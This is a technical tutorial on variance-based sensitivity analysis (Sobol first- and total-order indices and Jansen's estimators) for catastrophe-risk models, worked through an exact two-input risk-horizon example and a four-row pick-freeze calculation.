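# Sobol indices and Jansen estimators in catastrophe-risk models: finding the inputs that drive a risk horizon

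## What is a catastrophe-risk model, and what does it mean for an input to drive its result?

A catastrophe-risk model uses uncertain inputs, such as growth rates and danger thresholds, to calculate whether a global catastrophe happens, how probable it is, or when it occurs. If the catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, the model is an existential-risk model. Because the inputs are uncertain, a careful modeller reports a spread of results instead of a single number. Sensitivity analysis examines where that spread comes from. Sobol indices, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol', measure how much of the spread comes from each input and from combinations of inputs. Jansen estimators, from a 1999 paper by the statistician Michiel Jansen, are formulas for computing those indices from a model's results.

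### How such a model works

The modeller starts with the inputs, which are the uncertain quantities the model needs. Each input gets a probability distribution, which describes the range of possible values and how likely each part of that range is. A rule, which may be a line of arithmetic or a large computer program, then computes an output from one value of each input. Each evaluation of the rule is called a run. In Monte Carlo simulation, a computer does thousands of runs, each time drawing the input values at random from their distributions. The spread of the resulting outputs reflects the uncertainty of the inputs.

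*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) uses a small flood model that has all these parts. Eight inputs describe a stretch of river and the dyke beside it. For example, the maximum yearly flow follows a skewed distribution between 500 and 3,000 cubic metres per second, and the height of the dyke is uniformly distributed between 7 and 9 metres. The rule calculates how high the water rises, and if it rises above the top of the dyke, the river floods an industrial site. Some inputs are uncertain because they vary from year to year or place to place, others because nobody knows their true value or because measurements are inaccurate. The simulation treats all of these inputs the same way.

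A single run of a global catastrophe model may produce a probability, a yes or no (coded as 1 or 0), or a risk horizon, which is the number of years or the date at which the model crosses its catastrophe threshold. Apocalypse Clock, a web model of 23 global threats, displays such a year as its headline result, though its *Mission statement* warns that the year is not a validated forecast. A horizon becomes a yes or no once someone sets a deadline, and averaging many yes-or-no results gives a probability. But that average is a single number for the whole set of runs, so it has no variation to divide among the inputs. Sensitivity analysis therefore uses the outputs of the separate runs, and the analyst has to specify which output that is.

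### Where the numbers come from

Researchers have gauges and records for floods, but not for the end of civilisation. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) examines what they use instead, drawing on 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard.

Some of the claims rest on historical frequencies. Researchers count past asteroid impacts or supervolcanic eruptions and convert the count into a yearly probability. This method is unreliable when the record is short. If asteroids of a certain size strike with probability 0.004 per year, a century of observation will most likely contain no strikes, and an analyst who relies on it will underestimate the risk.

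Researchers often model an event that has never happened as a combination of events that have. Martin Hellman multiplied the probabilities of four successive steps to estimate the risk that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis leads to nuclear war. A fault tree, a diagram borrowed from safety engineering, extends this method to failures that can happen in several ways. Other researchers adapt existing models of climate, epidemics or asteroid orbits.

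Of the sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on the subjective judgement of the author or of other people. These included every source on artificial intelligence. Beard and colleagues want more expert judgement, in structured forms, but they found that few of those who offered estimates had trained themselves to judge their own uncertainty or even stated it.

One disagreement in their review shows how much a result can depend on the inputs. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, and separately Ron Fouchier, estimated the chance that gain-of-function research on influenza, which gives viruses new abilities in the laboratory, would cause a pandemic. They used the same simple model, in which a worker catches the virus and biosecurity then fails, but their answers differ by a factor of more than ten million. Because the model was the same, the whole difference must come from the inputs.

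Beard and colleagues point out that multiplying all the highest values of such uncertain numbers together, and then all the lowest, overstates the uncertainty, because several outliers coincide less often than any one of them occurs. Drawing the inputs at random from independent distributions avoids this problem, since runs with every input at its extreme then occur only as often as the distributions imply.

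### A model with two inputs

Suppose that some dangerous quantity grows exponentially, at a rate g per year. If its level today is x₀, its level after t years is x₀ times e^(gt). Catastrophe begins when it reaches a threshold x*. The risk horizon H is the time at which the two are equal:

x₀ · e^(gH) = x*

Dividing by x₀ and taking logarithms gives gH = ln(x*/x₀). Write D for the right-hand side, the logarithm of the threshold over the present level, and the result is

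H = D/g.

D measures how far away the threshold is. At D = 1 the threshold is about 2.7 times today's level, and at D = 3 it is about 20 times. As for g, a rate of 0.02 doubles the quantity every 35 years and a rate of 0.10 does so every 7. Now let D be uniform from 1 to 3 and g uniform from 0.02 to 0.10, which means that every value in the range is equally likely, and let the two be independent, so that learning one reveals nothing about the other. Call this the two-input horizon model. It describes no actual hazard, but it is small enough to solve exactly. Here is H, in years, at a few values:

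| | g = 0.02 | g = 0.06 | g = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | 50 | 16.7 | 10 |
| D = 2 | 100 | 33.3 | 20 |
| D = 3 | 150 | 50 | 30 |

The mean of H, its average over all combinations of D and g, is 40.2 years. That is higher than the 33.3 years at the centre of the table, because slow growth lengthens the horizon far more than fast growth shortens it. So a modeller who feeds in the middle value of every input does not get the average output back. (With a deadline of 30 years the same model gives yes-or-no results, and 42% of them are yes.)

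The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance between each run's output and the mean. For H the variance is 548 squared years, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 23.4 years. Squaring gives distant runs much more weight, so a run with a horizon of 150 years adds about thirty times as much to the variance as one with a horizon of 20. Variance is useful despite its odd units because, unlike the standard deviation, it splits into parts that add up exactly to the whole when the inputs are independent.

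### Changing one input at a time

The common way to look for an important input is to choose a baseline and move each input in turn while holding the others at their baseline values. With the centre of the table as the baseline, moving D across its range takes H from 16.7 to 50 years, a swing of 33 years. Moving the growth rate, g, takes H from 100 down to 20 years, a swing of 80 years, so g looks more than twice as important as D. This comparison takes only five runs, and any change in the output has only one possible cause. If a model just adds up separate contributions from its inputs, this method captures all of their effects.

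Because H is a ratio, the effects of D and g do not simply add. A distant threshold and slow growth together (D = 3, g = 0.02) give a horizon of 150 years. Adding their separate effects to the middle horizon gives 33.3 + 16.7 + 66.7, or about 117 years. The other 33 years are an interaction, an effect that the inputs have only in combination. The five runs stay in the middle row and the middle column, so none of them has a horizon above 100 years, although about one run in 32 of the full simulation does.

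The ranking can also change with the baseline. If the baseline is g = 0.02 instead, still with D = 2, varying D moves the horizon by 100 years, from 50 to 150, while varying g moves it by only 80. With the same model and the same ranges, an analyst who started from slow growth would report that D, the distance to the threshold, matters most.

This problem is worse in local sensitivity analysis, which uses the slope of the output at one point. At the centre of the table, faster growth shortens the horizon at a rate of 5.6 years per percentage point. The rate is 50 years per percentage point at g = 0.02 and 2 at g = 0.10.

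The share of input combinations that a one-at-a-time analysis covers shrinks quickly as inputs are added. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) gave a geometric proof of this in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If all possible combinations of input values form a box, the runs of a one-at-a-time analysis lie on lines through its centre, and so within the largest ball that fits inside. The ball fills 79% of the box with two inputs, 52% with three, and only 0.25% with ten. Saltelli (2016) therefore describes the analysis as leaving 99.75% of the combinations unexplored in a ten-input model. The true share is even higher, because the runs do not fill the ball.

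Despite its limits, modellers still use one-at-a-time analysis. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed 131 articles on real options, a technique for valuing the freedom to postpone or alter an investment. Their search covered only articles that mention sensitivity analysis. Of these, 66% used one-at-a-time analysis, and only four articles used global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the inputs together over their full ranges. They give the example of revenue, which is quantity times price, where changing one factor at a time misses the joint effect. Local methods still dominate in practically every discipline, according to Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*.

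### Averaging instead of holding still

Averaging over the other inputs avoids the need to choose a baseline. If we fix the growth rate g at 0.02 and let D vary over its whole range, the average of H is 100 years. This is the conditional mean of H at g = 0.02, the mean of all runs that share that value of g, whatever their other inputs. The conditional mean is 33 years at g = 0.06 and 20 years at g = 0.10. If we instead fix D and let g vary, it is 20 years at D = 1, 40 at D = 2 and 60 at D = 3. The more the conditional mean varies as an input changes, the more that input shifts H on its own. An input that hardly changes the conditional mean may still affect H in combination with others.

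We can also ask how much uncertainty would remain if we learned an input's value. If growth is fast, g = 0.10, the horizon must lie between 10 and 30 years, and its variance falls from 548 to 33. If growth is instead slow, g = 0.02, the horizon lies between 50 and 150 years and its variance rises to 833, so learning g leaves the analyst less certain about the date. Because the remaining variance depends on the value of g, a measure of g's importance has to average that variance over the values g might take, weighted by their probability.

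An input drives a model's result to the extent that learning its true value, alone or together with other inputs, would reduce the variance of the output on average. This definition is about uncertainty, so it can differ from the ordinary meaning of "drive". If the growth rate g were known to be exactly 0.06, it would contribute nothing to the variance, even though H cannot be computed without it and a different rate would move the date by decades.

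### Where the method came from

Karl Pearson had proposed a forerunner of Sobol' indices, the correlation ratio, by 1905, and in the 1970s Cukier and co-workers developed a related test, based on Fourier analysis and used mainly in chemistry. Sobol' (1990) introduced the general method in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, which later authors usually cite by its 1993 English translation. Sobol' proved that a function of many inputs can be written as a sum of terms, some depending on one input and others on several, and proposed a Monte Carlo algorithm for estimating the function's sensitivity to any group of inputs. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, Sobol′ (2001) called the indices "more or less evident" and the algorithm the breakthrough, because it needs only the values of the function, so a modeller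 can apply it to a program without examining the code.

Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, added an index of an input's total effect, which includes all its interactions with the other inputs. Jansen (1999), in *Analysis of variance designs for model output*, described an input's individual effect as the variance that would disappear, on average, if that input became perfectly known, and its total effect as the variance that would remain if every other input were known. Jansen estimated the total effect from squared differences between pairs of runs and tested the approach on a product of two uncertain inputs. H has the same form when written as D times 1/g.

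## What do first-order and total-order Sobol indices measure?

The first-order index of an input is the share of the output variance that the input accounts for on its own. The total-order index also includes the share from its interactions with other inputs. Both come from writing the model's output as a sum of terms. If the inputs are independent, each term contributes its own part of the variance, and the indices are sums of those parts divided by the total variance.

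### Splitting the output into terms

Write Y for the output of a model and X_1, X_2 and so on for its inputs. With three inputs, the decomposition is

Y = f₀ + f_1(X_1) + f_2(X_2) + f_3(X_3) + f_12(X_1, X_2) + f_13(X_1, X_3) + f_23(X_2, X_3) + f_123(X_1, X_2, X_3).

The constant f₀ is the mean output, E[Y]. The single-input terms come from the conditional mean, written E[Y | X_i]:

f_i = E[Y | X_i] − f₀.

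A pair term is the part of the pair's conditional mean that the constant and the two single-input terms leave unexplained:

f_ij = E[Y | X_i, X_j] − f_i − f_j − f₀.

Larger groups follow the same rule. Owen (2012) describes it in *Variance components and generalized Sobol’ indices* as subtracting the effects of all smaller groups within the group, then averaging the remainder over the inputs outside it. A model with k inputs has 2^k terms including the constant, so three inputs give 8 terms and ten give 1,024.

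Infinitely many sums of this form equal the function, but this is the only one in which every term except the constant averages to zero over each of its own inputs. Statisticians call it the analysis of variance. According to Owen, it began in 1923 with Fisher and Mackenzie, who applied it to experiments with a finite grid of conditions. Hoeffding extended it to general functions in 1948, and Sobol' derived it differently in 1969.

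The two-input horizon model, H = D/g, has only four terms. They depend on the mean of D, which is 2, and the mean of 1/g. When g is uniform from a to b, its probability density is 1/(b − a), so

E[1/g] = (1/(b − a)) ∫ (1/g) dg = ln(b/a)/(b − a) = ln(5)/0.08 = 20.118,

with the integral running from a = 0.02 to b = 0.10. Because D and g are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, and

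f₀ = E[D] · E[1/g] = 2 × 20.118 = 40.236 years.

At a fixed D the average horizon is 20.118 · D, and at a fixed g it is 2/g. Subtracting f₀ from each gives the single-input terms:

f_D = 20.118 · (D − 2)

f_g = 2 · (1/g − 20.118)

Subtracting all three terms from D/g leaves the interaction, which factorises neatly:

f_Dg = D/g − 20.118 · D − 2/g + 40.236 = (D − 2) · (1/g − 20.118).

For a distant threshold and slow growth (D = 3, g = 0.02), the constant is 40.2 years, the D term 20.1, the g term 59.8 and the interaction 29.9, which sum to the correct horizon of 150 years. The interaction is slightly smaller than the 33 years found when the comparison started from the middle of the table, because the decomposition starts from averages instead of a baseline. With a near threshold and the same slow growth (D = 1, g = 0.02), the interaction is −29.9 years, so it averages to zero over D.

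### Why the variances add up

The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances if the terms are uncorrelated. Terms that average to zero are uncorrelated if the product of any two also averages to zero.

For f_D and f_g this follows from independence, because the average of their product is the product of their averages, and both averages are zero. The interaction term f_Dg shares an input with each of the others, so it needs another step. At any fixed value of D, f_D is constant and f_Dg averages to zero over g, so their product averages to zero over g and therefore over both inputs. The same argument works for any model with independent inputs, since at least one of any two different terms contains an input that the other lacks, and averaging their product over that input first gives zero.

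The output variance is therefore the sum of the variances of all the terms:

Var(Y) = sum of all V_i + sum of all V_ij + … ,

where V_i is the variance of f_i, V_ij the variance of f_ij, and so on up to the term that contains every input. If the inputs depend on one another, this sum generally fails. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance*, a 2024 paper, describes the need for independent inputs as a major limitation of these measures.

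For the horizon model, the remaining ingredients are the variances of D and 1/g. A uniform distribution has a variance of its width squared over 12, so Var(D) = 2²/12 = 1/3. For 1/g, the mean square is

E[1/g²] = (1/(b − a)) ∫ (1/g²) dg = (1/a − 1/b)/(b − a) = 1/(ab) = 1/0.002 = 500,

and so Var(1/g) = 500 − 20.118² = 500 − 404.733 = 95.267. The three parts of the variance are then

V_D = 20.118² · Var(D) = 404.733/3 = 134.91

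V_g = 2² · Var(1/g) = 4 × 95.267 = 381.07

V_Dg = Var(D) · Var(1/g) = 95.267/3 = 31.76

The last line uses the fact that the variance of a product of two independent, mean-zero quantities is the product of their variances.

| Source of variance | Variance (squared years) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| D alone | 134.91 | 0.246 |
| g alone | 381.07 | 0.696 |
| Interaction of D and g | 31.76 | 0.058 |
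| Total | 547.74 | 1.000 |

Calculating the variance of H directly gives the same total. The mean of D² is 1/3 + 2² = 13/3, so the mean of H² is 13/3 × 500 = 2,166.7. Subtracting the squared mean horizon, 1,618.9, leaves about 547.7.

### The first-order index

The first-order index of input i is its single-input variance as a share of the whole:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y).

*Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008) explains the numerator of the first-order index with a scatterplot of the output of every run against one input. The plot is divided into thin vertical slices, and the numerator is the variance of the mean outputs in those slices. The index is high if the means rise or fall steeply across the plot and zero if they stay level.

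The index also has a reading in terms of learning. For any input, the variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X_i]) + E[Var(Y | X_i)].

The second part is the average variance that remains once X_i is known. The first part is therefore the average reduction in variance, and S_i is this reduction as a share of the original variance.

In the horizon model, S_D = 0.246 and S_g = 0.696. Learning the growth rate g would leave a variance of Var(D)/g², which averages 500/3, or 166.7, down 70% from the original 547.7. Learning D would leave an average variance of 412.8, down 25%. So g ranks well ahead of D, and unlike the one-at-a-time ranking, this one needs no baseline.

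The variance can still go up, as it does at g = 0.02. This happens for any g below about 0.0247, which has a probability of roughly 6%. Saltelli and colleagues call choosing an input to measure this way a gamble, because nobody knows beforehand where in its range the true value lies. Measuring a different input could turn out better.

### The total-order index

The total-order index takes the opposite starting point, in which every input except X_i is already known:

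T_i = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X_i)] / Var(Y).

If every input except X_i were known, only X_i could still change the output. The total-order index T_i is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, and that learning X_i would then remove.

This share includes every interaction that involves X_i. Knowing all the other inputs removes the variance of every term that omits X_i, and what is left belongs to the terms that contain it. In a model with three inputs,

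T_1 = S_1 + S_12 + S_13 + S_123,

where S_12 is V_12 divided by the total variance, and so on.

For the horizon model, if g is known, the remaining variance averages Var(D) · E[1/g²] = 500/3 = 166.7, so T_D = 166.7/547.7 = 0.304. If D is known instead, the remaining variance averages E[D²] · Var(1/g) = 13/3 × 95.267 = 412.8, so T_g = 0.754. Each total-order index exceeds the corresponding first-order index by 0.058, the interaction's share of the variance. On average, learning D removes 25% of the original variance if D is learned first and 30% if it is learned after g.

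The two first-order indices sum to 0.942 and the two total-order indices to 1.058. In any model with independent inputs, the S_i sum to at most 1, because the shares of variance are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the first-order indices leave out the interactions. The T_i sum to at least 1 because they count each interaction more than once. A pair interaction appears in the total-order indices of two inputs, and a three-way interaction in those of three. Both sums equal 1 only when the model is additive, meaning it has no interactions.

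Owen shows that the sum of the T_i equals the mean dimension, which is the average number of inputs in each term, weighted by the term's share of the variance. The horizon model's mean dimension of 1.058 indicates that the model is close to additive in terms of variance.

### What a zero means

T_i is zero if and only if X_i has no effect on the output, whatever the other inputs are. The numerator of T_i is an average of variances, which cannot be negative, so it is zero only if the variance is zero at every combination of the other inputs that has any probability of occurring. Conversely, an input with no effect leaves no variance once the others are known. A modeller can therefore set an input with T_i = 0 to any value in its range without changing the result. This applies only to the output and input ranges in the analysis, and the same input might matter for another output of the same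 model.

An input that leaves the conditional mean level can still have a large effect on individual runs, so S_i = 0 does not justify fixing it. Saltelli and colleagues construct an example with eight inputs. Four quantities, each as likely to be negative as positive, are multiplied by four uncertain weights, and the output is the sum of the products. Positive and negative outputs balance, so the average output is zero whatever value a weight takes, and all four weights have a first-order index of exactly zero. But a larger weight makes the output vary more in both directions, and the weight on the most variable quantity has a total-order index of 0.578. Fixing that weight because its S_i is zero would wrongly remove much of the model's uncertainty.

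### Pairs and groups of inputs

A second-order index measures the interaction of a particular pair:

S_ij = V_ij / Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X_i, X_j]) / Var(Y) − S_i − S_j.

Second-order indices show which inputs interact, whereas the gap T_i − S_i shows only how much input i interacts with all the others together. In the eight-input model, the gap for the largest weight is 0.578, and the second-order indices show that all of it comes from that weight's interaction with the quantity it multiplies.

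The horizon model has one second-order index, S_Dg = 0.058. Sobol′ showed that when interactions are dropped from a model, the resulting error, as a share of the output variance, equals the sum of the dropped indices. By this measure, the simplified model f₀ + f_D + f_g has an error of about 6%. But the error can still be large for rare combinations of inputs. For a distant threshold and slow growth, the simplified model gives a horizon of 120 years instead of 150.

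Analysts can also treat several inputs as one. The index of a group is the share of variance expected to disappear if somebody learned all its members together:

S_group = Var(E[Y | all inputs in the group]) / Var(Y).

*Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity maps using basis expansions*, another 2024 paper, calls this type of quantity a "closed" index. A group's closed index includes its members' first-order indices and all the interactions among them, so the index for inputs 1 and 2 is S_1 + S_2 + S_12. The group's total-order index also includes interactions with inputs outside the group, and equals 1 minus the closed index of all those outside inputs. In the horizon model each group is a single input, so T_D = 1 − S_g = 1 − 0.696 = 0.304, as before.

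Grouping inputs is useful when they come from different kinds of source. Saltelli and colleagues suggest reading their model as a composite indicator, in which statistical offices supply the data (the four quantities) and experts supply the weights. The data then have a group index of 0.20, and the weights have a group index of 0. The remaining 0.80 comes from interactions between the two groups, so neither group alone accounts for most of the uncertainty.

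Calculating every index quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, because ten inputs already have 1,023 indices. Saltelli and colleagues recommend the full set of S_i and T_i as a good summary, which is only 20 numbers for ten inputs.

### Ranking inputs and fixing inputs

Analysts usually use first-order indices to rank inputs by how much learning each input's value would reduce the variance. This is called factor prioritisation, and *The battle of total-order sensitivity estimators* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a common use of these indices. The top-ranked input is the one most worth measuring, if measuring each costs the same. In the horizon model, that input is the growth rate.

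Ranking inputs by S_i is less useful when the first-order indices sum to much less than 1. Sobol′ describes a model whose inputs include the amounts of two chemical elements. Each element may have a small first-order index while their interaction has a large index, which suggests that compounds of the two are important. A ranking by S_i would place both elements near the bottom.

Modellers use total-order indices to find inputs they can fix at a single value, which is called factor fixing. This makes a model simpler to run and easier to examine. Saltelli and colleagues point out that it also helps when a model is used in a political or scientific controversy, because if most of the model's inputs have no effect on the result, critics can accuse its owners of using complexity to discourage investigation. Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur (2022), in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis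 of numerical models using R*, add that fixing suits models built on physical laws, where removing an input altogether may be impractical.

In practice T_i is rarely exactly zero, so the modeller has to decide when it is small enough to fix the input. Sobol’, Tarantola and colleagues (2007), in *Estimating the approximation error when fixing unessential factors in global sensitivity analysis*, observe that modellers often fix inputs without knowing how large an error this causes. Wang, Guillaume and colleagues likewise found that environmental modellers had paid little attention to how fixing inputs affects predictions.

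Sobol′ gives limits on the error from fixing an input, measured as the average squared difference between the original and simplified models, divided by the output variance. Replacing the whole model with its mean output would give an error of 1. Fixing an input gives an error of at least its T_i. If the fixed value is drawn at random from the input's distribution, the error averages twice T_i and is below three times T_i at least half the time.

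When T_i is not small, the error depends a lot on the value at which the input is fixed. Fixing D at 2 in the horizon model gives an error of 0.304, the smallest possible. Fixing it at 1 or 3 gives an error of 1.22, which is worse than ignoring both inputs and reporting 40.2 years every time.

Inputs that each look negligible may still matter as a group. Sobol′ analyses a product of eight factors with two important inputs, each with a first-order index of 0.329, and six minor ones, each with a first-order index of 0.021. The total-order index of each minor input is only about 0.04. The two important inputs have an interaction index of 0.110, so their group index is 0.329 + 0.329 + 0.110 = 0.768. The total-order index of the six minor inputs as a group is therefore 1 − 0.768 = 0.232, and fixing all six would give an error of at least 23% of the variance. Before fixing several inputs at once,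 a modeller should calculate the total-order index of the whole group.

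## How do Jansen's formulas estimate the indices?

The horizon model is a single division, so an analyst can calculate its indices exactly with integrals. Most catastrophe-risk models are computer programs, and the analyst has to estimate their indices from runs. Jansen's formulas estimate the indices by comparing pairs of runs that share some input values.

### Why nested sampling is wasteful

The most direct way to estimate S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y) is nested sampling, a loop of runs inside a loop of input values. The analyst fixes input i at one value, does many runs with the other inputs drawn at random, and averages the outputs. The analyst then repeats this for many values of input i and calculates the variance of the averages. With 1,000 values and 1,000 runs at each, one index takes a million runs. Each index needs a new set of runs, so both indices for ten inputs would take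 20 million.

Using fewer runs in the inner loop saves computation but biases the estimate upward. An average of n runs has a random error, which adds to the spread of the averages and makes S_i too high. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, give the expected excess in the numerator as (Var(Y) − V_i)/n. For D in the horizon model, V_i is 134.9 and the rest of the variance is 412.8, so ten inner runs would raise the numerator to about 176 and S_D from 0.246 to 0.32. More inner runs reduce the bias but leave fewer values of D for the same total number of runs. Even with the best split between the two loops, halving the typical error takes about eight times as many runs, compared with four times for an ordinary Monte Carlo average. Zhang and Chen also propose a corrected version that brings this back to four times.

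The averages needed for first-order indices can also be estimated with fewer model runs. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Different numerical estimators for main effect global sensitivity indices*, sort one set of N runs by the value of an input and cut it into about √N equal slices, like those of the scatterplot described earlier. The same runs can be re-sorted for each input. In most of their tests, this method was more accurate than the four direct formulas they compared it with, which did not include Jansen's. It does not extend to total-order indices, which would require sorting the runs by all the other inputs at once.

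The numerator of T_i is an average of variances, and two runs are enough to estimate each variance without bias. If y and y′ are the outputs of two runs that differ only in input i, their sample variance is (y − y′)²/2. One such estimate is very noisy, but averaging over thousands of settings of the other inputs removes most of the noise, so the inner loop needs only two runs per setting.

### The matrices A, B and A_B(i)

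The standard design produces suitable pairs for every input at once. It starts with two matrices, A and B, each with one column for each of the k inputs and N rows, where N is the base sample size. Each row is a complete set of input values. The usual way to make the matrices is to generate one table with 2k columns and split it down the middle (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2022, *sensobol*).

For each input i, the analyst then makes another matrix, A_B(i), which is a copy of A with column i taken from B. Compare the same row of each matrix:

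- A and A_B(i) have the same values for every input except i.
- B and A_B(i) have the same value for input i and different values for everything else.

For example, if a row of A is D = 1.5, g = 0.04 and the same row of B is D = 2.4, g = 0.08, then that row of A_B(D) is D = 2.4, g = 0.04. This threshold and growth rate never occurred together in the original draws. Combining them is valid only because the inputs are independent. If distant thresholds usually went with fast growth, the swap would create combinations that rarely occur.

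The matrices A and B need N runs each, as does each of the k matrices A_B(i), for a total of N(k + 2). With ten inputs and N = 1,000, that is 12,000 runs for all 20 indices. An analyst who wants only the total-order indices can skip the runs of B, which reduces the total to N(k + 1). Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022) do this in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*. Adding the mirror-image matrices, B with column i taken from A, raises the total to 2N(k + 1) runs and lets the analyst estimate second-order indices too. Mohammadi and colleagues call this sampling method the pick-freeze scheme, because it freezes some inputs and picks new values for the others.

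### Deriving the two formulas

Let Y and Y′ be the outputs of two runs that share the values of some inputs, Z, and have independent draws of the rest. Once Z is known, Y and Y′ are independent and have the same distribution. Expanding the square gives

E[(Y − Y′)² | Z] = E[Y² | Z] − 2 · E[Y | Z]² + E[Y² | Z] = 2 · Var(Y | Z).

Averaging over Z and halving both sides gives

½ · E[(Y − Y′)²] = E[Var(Y | Z)].

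So half the mean squared difference between two such runs is the average variance that remains once the shared inputs are known. Both of Jansen's formulas follow from this.

For the total-order index, the shared inputs must be all of them except i. The rows of A and A_B(i) fit this, and dividing by the output variance V gives

T_i ≈ mean of [f(A) − f(A_B(i))]² / (2V),

where f(A) is the output for a row of A and the mean is over the N rows.

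For the first-order index, the runs must share only input i, as the rows of B and A_B(i) do. Half their mean squared difference estimates E[Var(Y | X_i)], which is the share 1 − S_i of the variance, so

S_i ≈ 1 − mean of [f(B) − f(A_B(i))]² / (2V).

The total-order formula agrees with the earlier calculation for the horizon model. Two runs that share g differ by (D − D′)/g. Half the mean square of that difference is ½ × 2/3 × 500 = 166.7, the same remaining variance that gave T_D = 0.304.

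The total-order formula predates Jansen's work. Lo Piano and colleagues, following a remark by Sobol′, credit it to a 1982 paper in Russian by Šaltenis and Dzemyda and name it after Šaltenis.

Papers also differ in how they label the matrices. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (Hridoy, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) defines a matrix C(i) as B with column i taken from A. This reverses the roles of A and B, so its formula for S_i compares C(i) with A and its formula for T_i compares C(i) with B. Either convention is correct, but an analyst who builds A_B(i) and applies the formulas written for C(i) will get 1 − T_i in place of S_i and 1 − S_i in place of T_i. In the horizon model, this would give D a first-order index of 0.696 and a total-order index of 0.754, which are the correct values for g. The indices of the two inputs would be swapped, and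 nothing in the results would look wrong. It is safer to remember the formulas by the runs they compare than by the matrix letters, since T_i comes from pairs of runs that differ only in input i, and S_i from pairs that share only input i.

### Four rows by hand

This example uses a base sample of four rows, which is far too small for a real analysis but enough to show every step. The horizon model has two inputs, so four rows require 4 × (2 + 2) = 16 runs. Each pair below is (D, g), and the horizons are in years.

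| Row | A | B | f(A) | f(B) | f(A_B(D)) | f(A_B(g)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 0.04) | (2.4, 0.08) | 37.5 | 30 | 60 | 18.75 |
| 2 | (2.5, 0.05) | (1.2, 0.04) | 50 | 30 | 24 | 62.5 |
| 3 | (2.0, 0.08) | (1.6, 0.05) | 25 | 32 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | (1.2, 0.10) | (2.0, 0.05) | 12 | 40 | 20 | 24 |

The eight horizons from A and B have a mean of 32.06 years. Their mean square is 1,137.4, and subtracting the squared mean, 1,028.0, leaves the variance, V = 109.4. Both formulas divide by 2V, which is 218.8.

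| Index | Squared differences, rows 1 to 4 | Mean | Estimate | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T_D | 506.25, 676, 25, 64 | 317.8 | 1.45 | 0.304 |
| T_g | 351.56, 156.25, 225, 144 | 219.2 | 1.00 | 0.754 |
| S_D | 900, 36, 144, 400 | 370.0 | −0.69 | 0.246 |
| S_g | 126.56, 1,056.25, 64, 256 | 375.7 | −0.72 | 0.696 |

The arithmetic is right and the estimates are useless. All four are impossible or nearly so, and both pairs rank D above g.

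Much of the error comes from V, which is only a fifth of the true variance. V is too small because the longest horizons come from slow growth, and none of the eight sampled growth rates is below 0.04, although a quarter of the range is. Eight independent draws would all miss that quarter about 10% of the time. Using the true variance of 547.7 brings T_D to 0.29, which is close to correct, but T_g falls to 0.20, which is too low because its squared differences also come from samples without slow growth. Both first-order estimates would be about 0.66.

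Programs also calculate V in different ways. Puy and colleagues divide the sum of squares by 2N − 1 instead of 2N, which gives 125.0 here. Lo Piano and colleagues use only the runs of A, which gives 266.7 with a divisor of N − 1. These choices make little difference when the table has thousands of rows.

### Which impossible values can appear

A true index lies between 0 and 1. Jansen's formula for T_i is an average of squares divided by a variance, so its estimate is never negative but can exceed 1, as T_D does here. The formula for S_i subtracts such a ratio from 1, so its estimate never exceeds 1 but can be negative, and far below zero in a small sample. A negative estimate of S_i means that the sample is too small for so small an index, or that a few extreme runs dominate the sample, not that the input reduces the variance.

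An estimate of S_i can also exceed the estimate of T_i for the same input, although the true S_i never exceeds the true T_i. This happens in an example in the documentation of OpenTURNS's *JansenSensitivityAlgorithm*, which uses Jansen's formulas for both indices. The example analyses a standard three-input test function with a base sample of 10,000. For the second input, the estimated first-order index is 0.457 and the estimated total-order index is 0.434. The true indices are equal, at 0.442, because this input has no interactions.

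At any sample size, the total-order formula gives a T_i of exactly zero for an input that has no effect on the output, because replacing that input's column leaves f(A) and f(A_B(i)) equal in every row. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) recommends Jansen's estimator partly for this reason. The first-order formula can give such an input a nonzero estimate. If the horizon model had a third input with no effect, the four rows would give it a T of 0 and an S of −0.47. The first-order formula does give an S_i of exactly 1 when one input completely determines the output, because the runs of B and A_B(i) are then identical.

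These exact results assume that a model always returns the same output for the same inputs. Hridoy and colleagues study a disease model in which chance also decides who gets infected and whether the pathogen dies out, so two runs with identical inputs differ. They average K simulations at each row, but some noise remains and adds to every squared difference, so an input with no effect would appear to have some. To correct for this, they estimate the variance of the noise at each row, divide it by K, and subtract the result for both members of a pair from their squared difference. They remove the noise from V in the same way. In one analysis they used a base sample of 500 and ran 100 simulations at each row instead of one.

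### The older product form

Sobol' originally estimated the first-order index from products of runs instead of differences. If two runs, Y and Y′, share only input i, then

V_i = E[Y · Y′] − E[Y]².

This holds because Y and Y′ are independent once X_i is known, so the average of their product is the average of E[Y | X_i]². For D in the horizon model, the formula subtracts 1,618.9 from 1,753.8 to get 134.9. A 5% sampling error in either of the first two numbers would be more than half of that difference.

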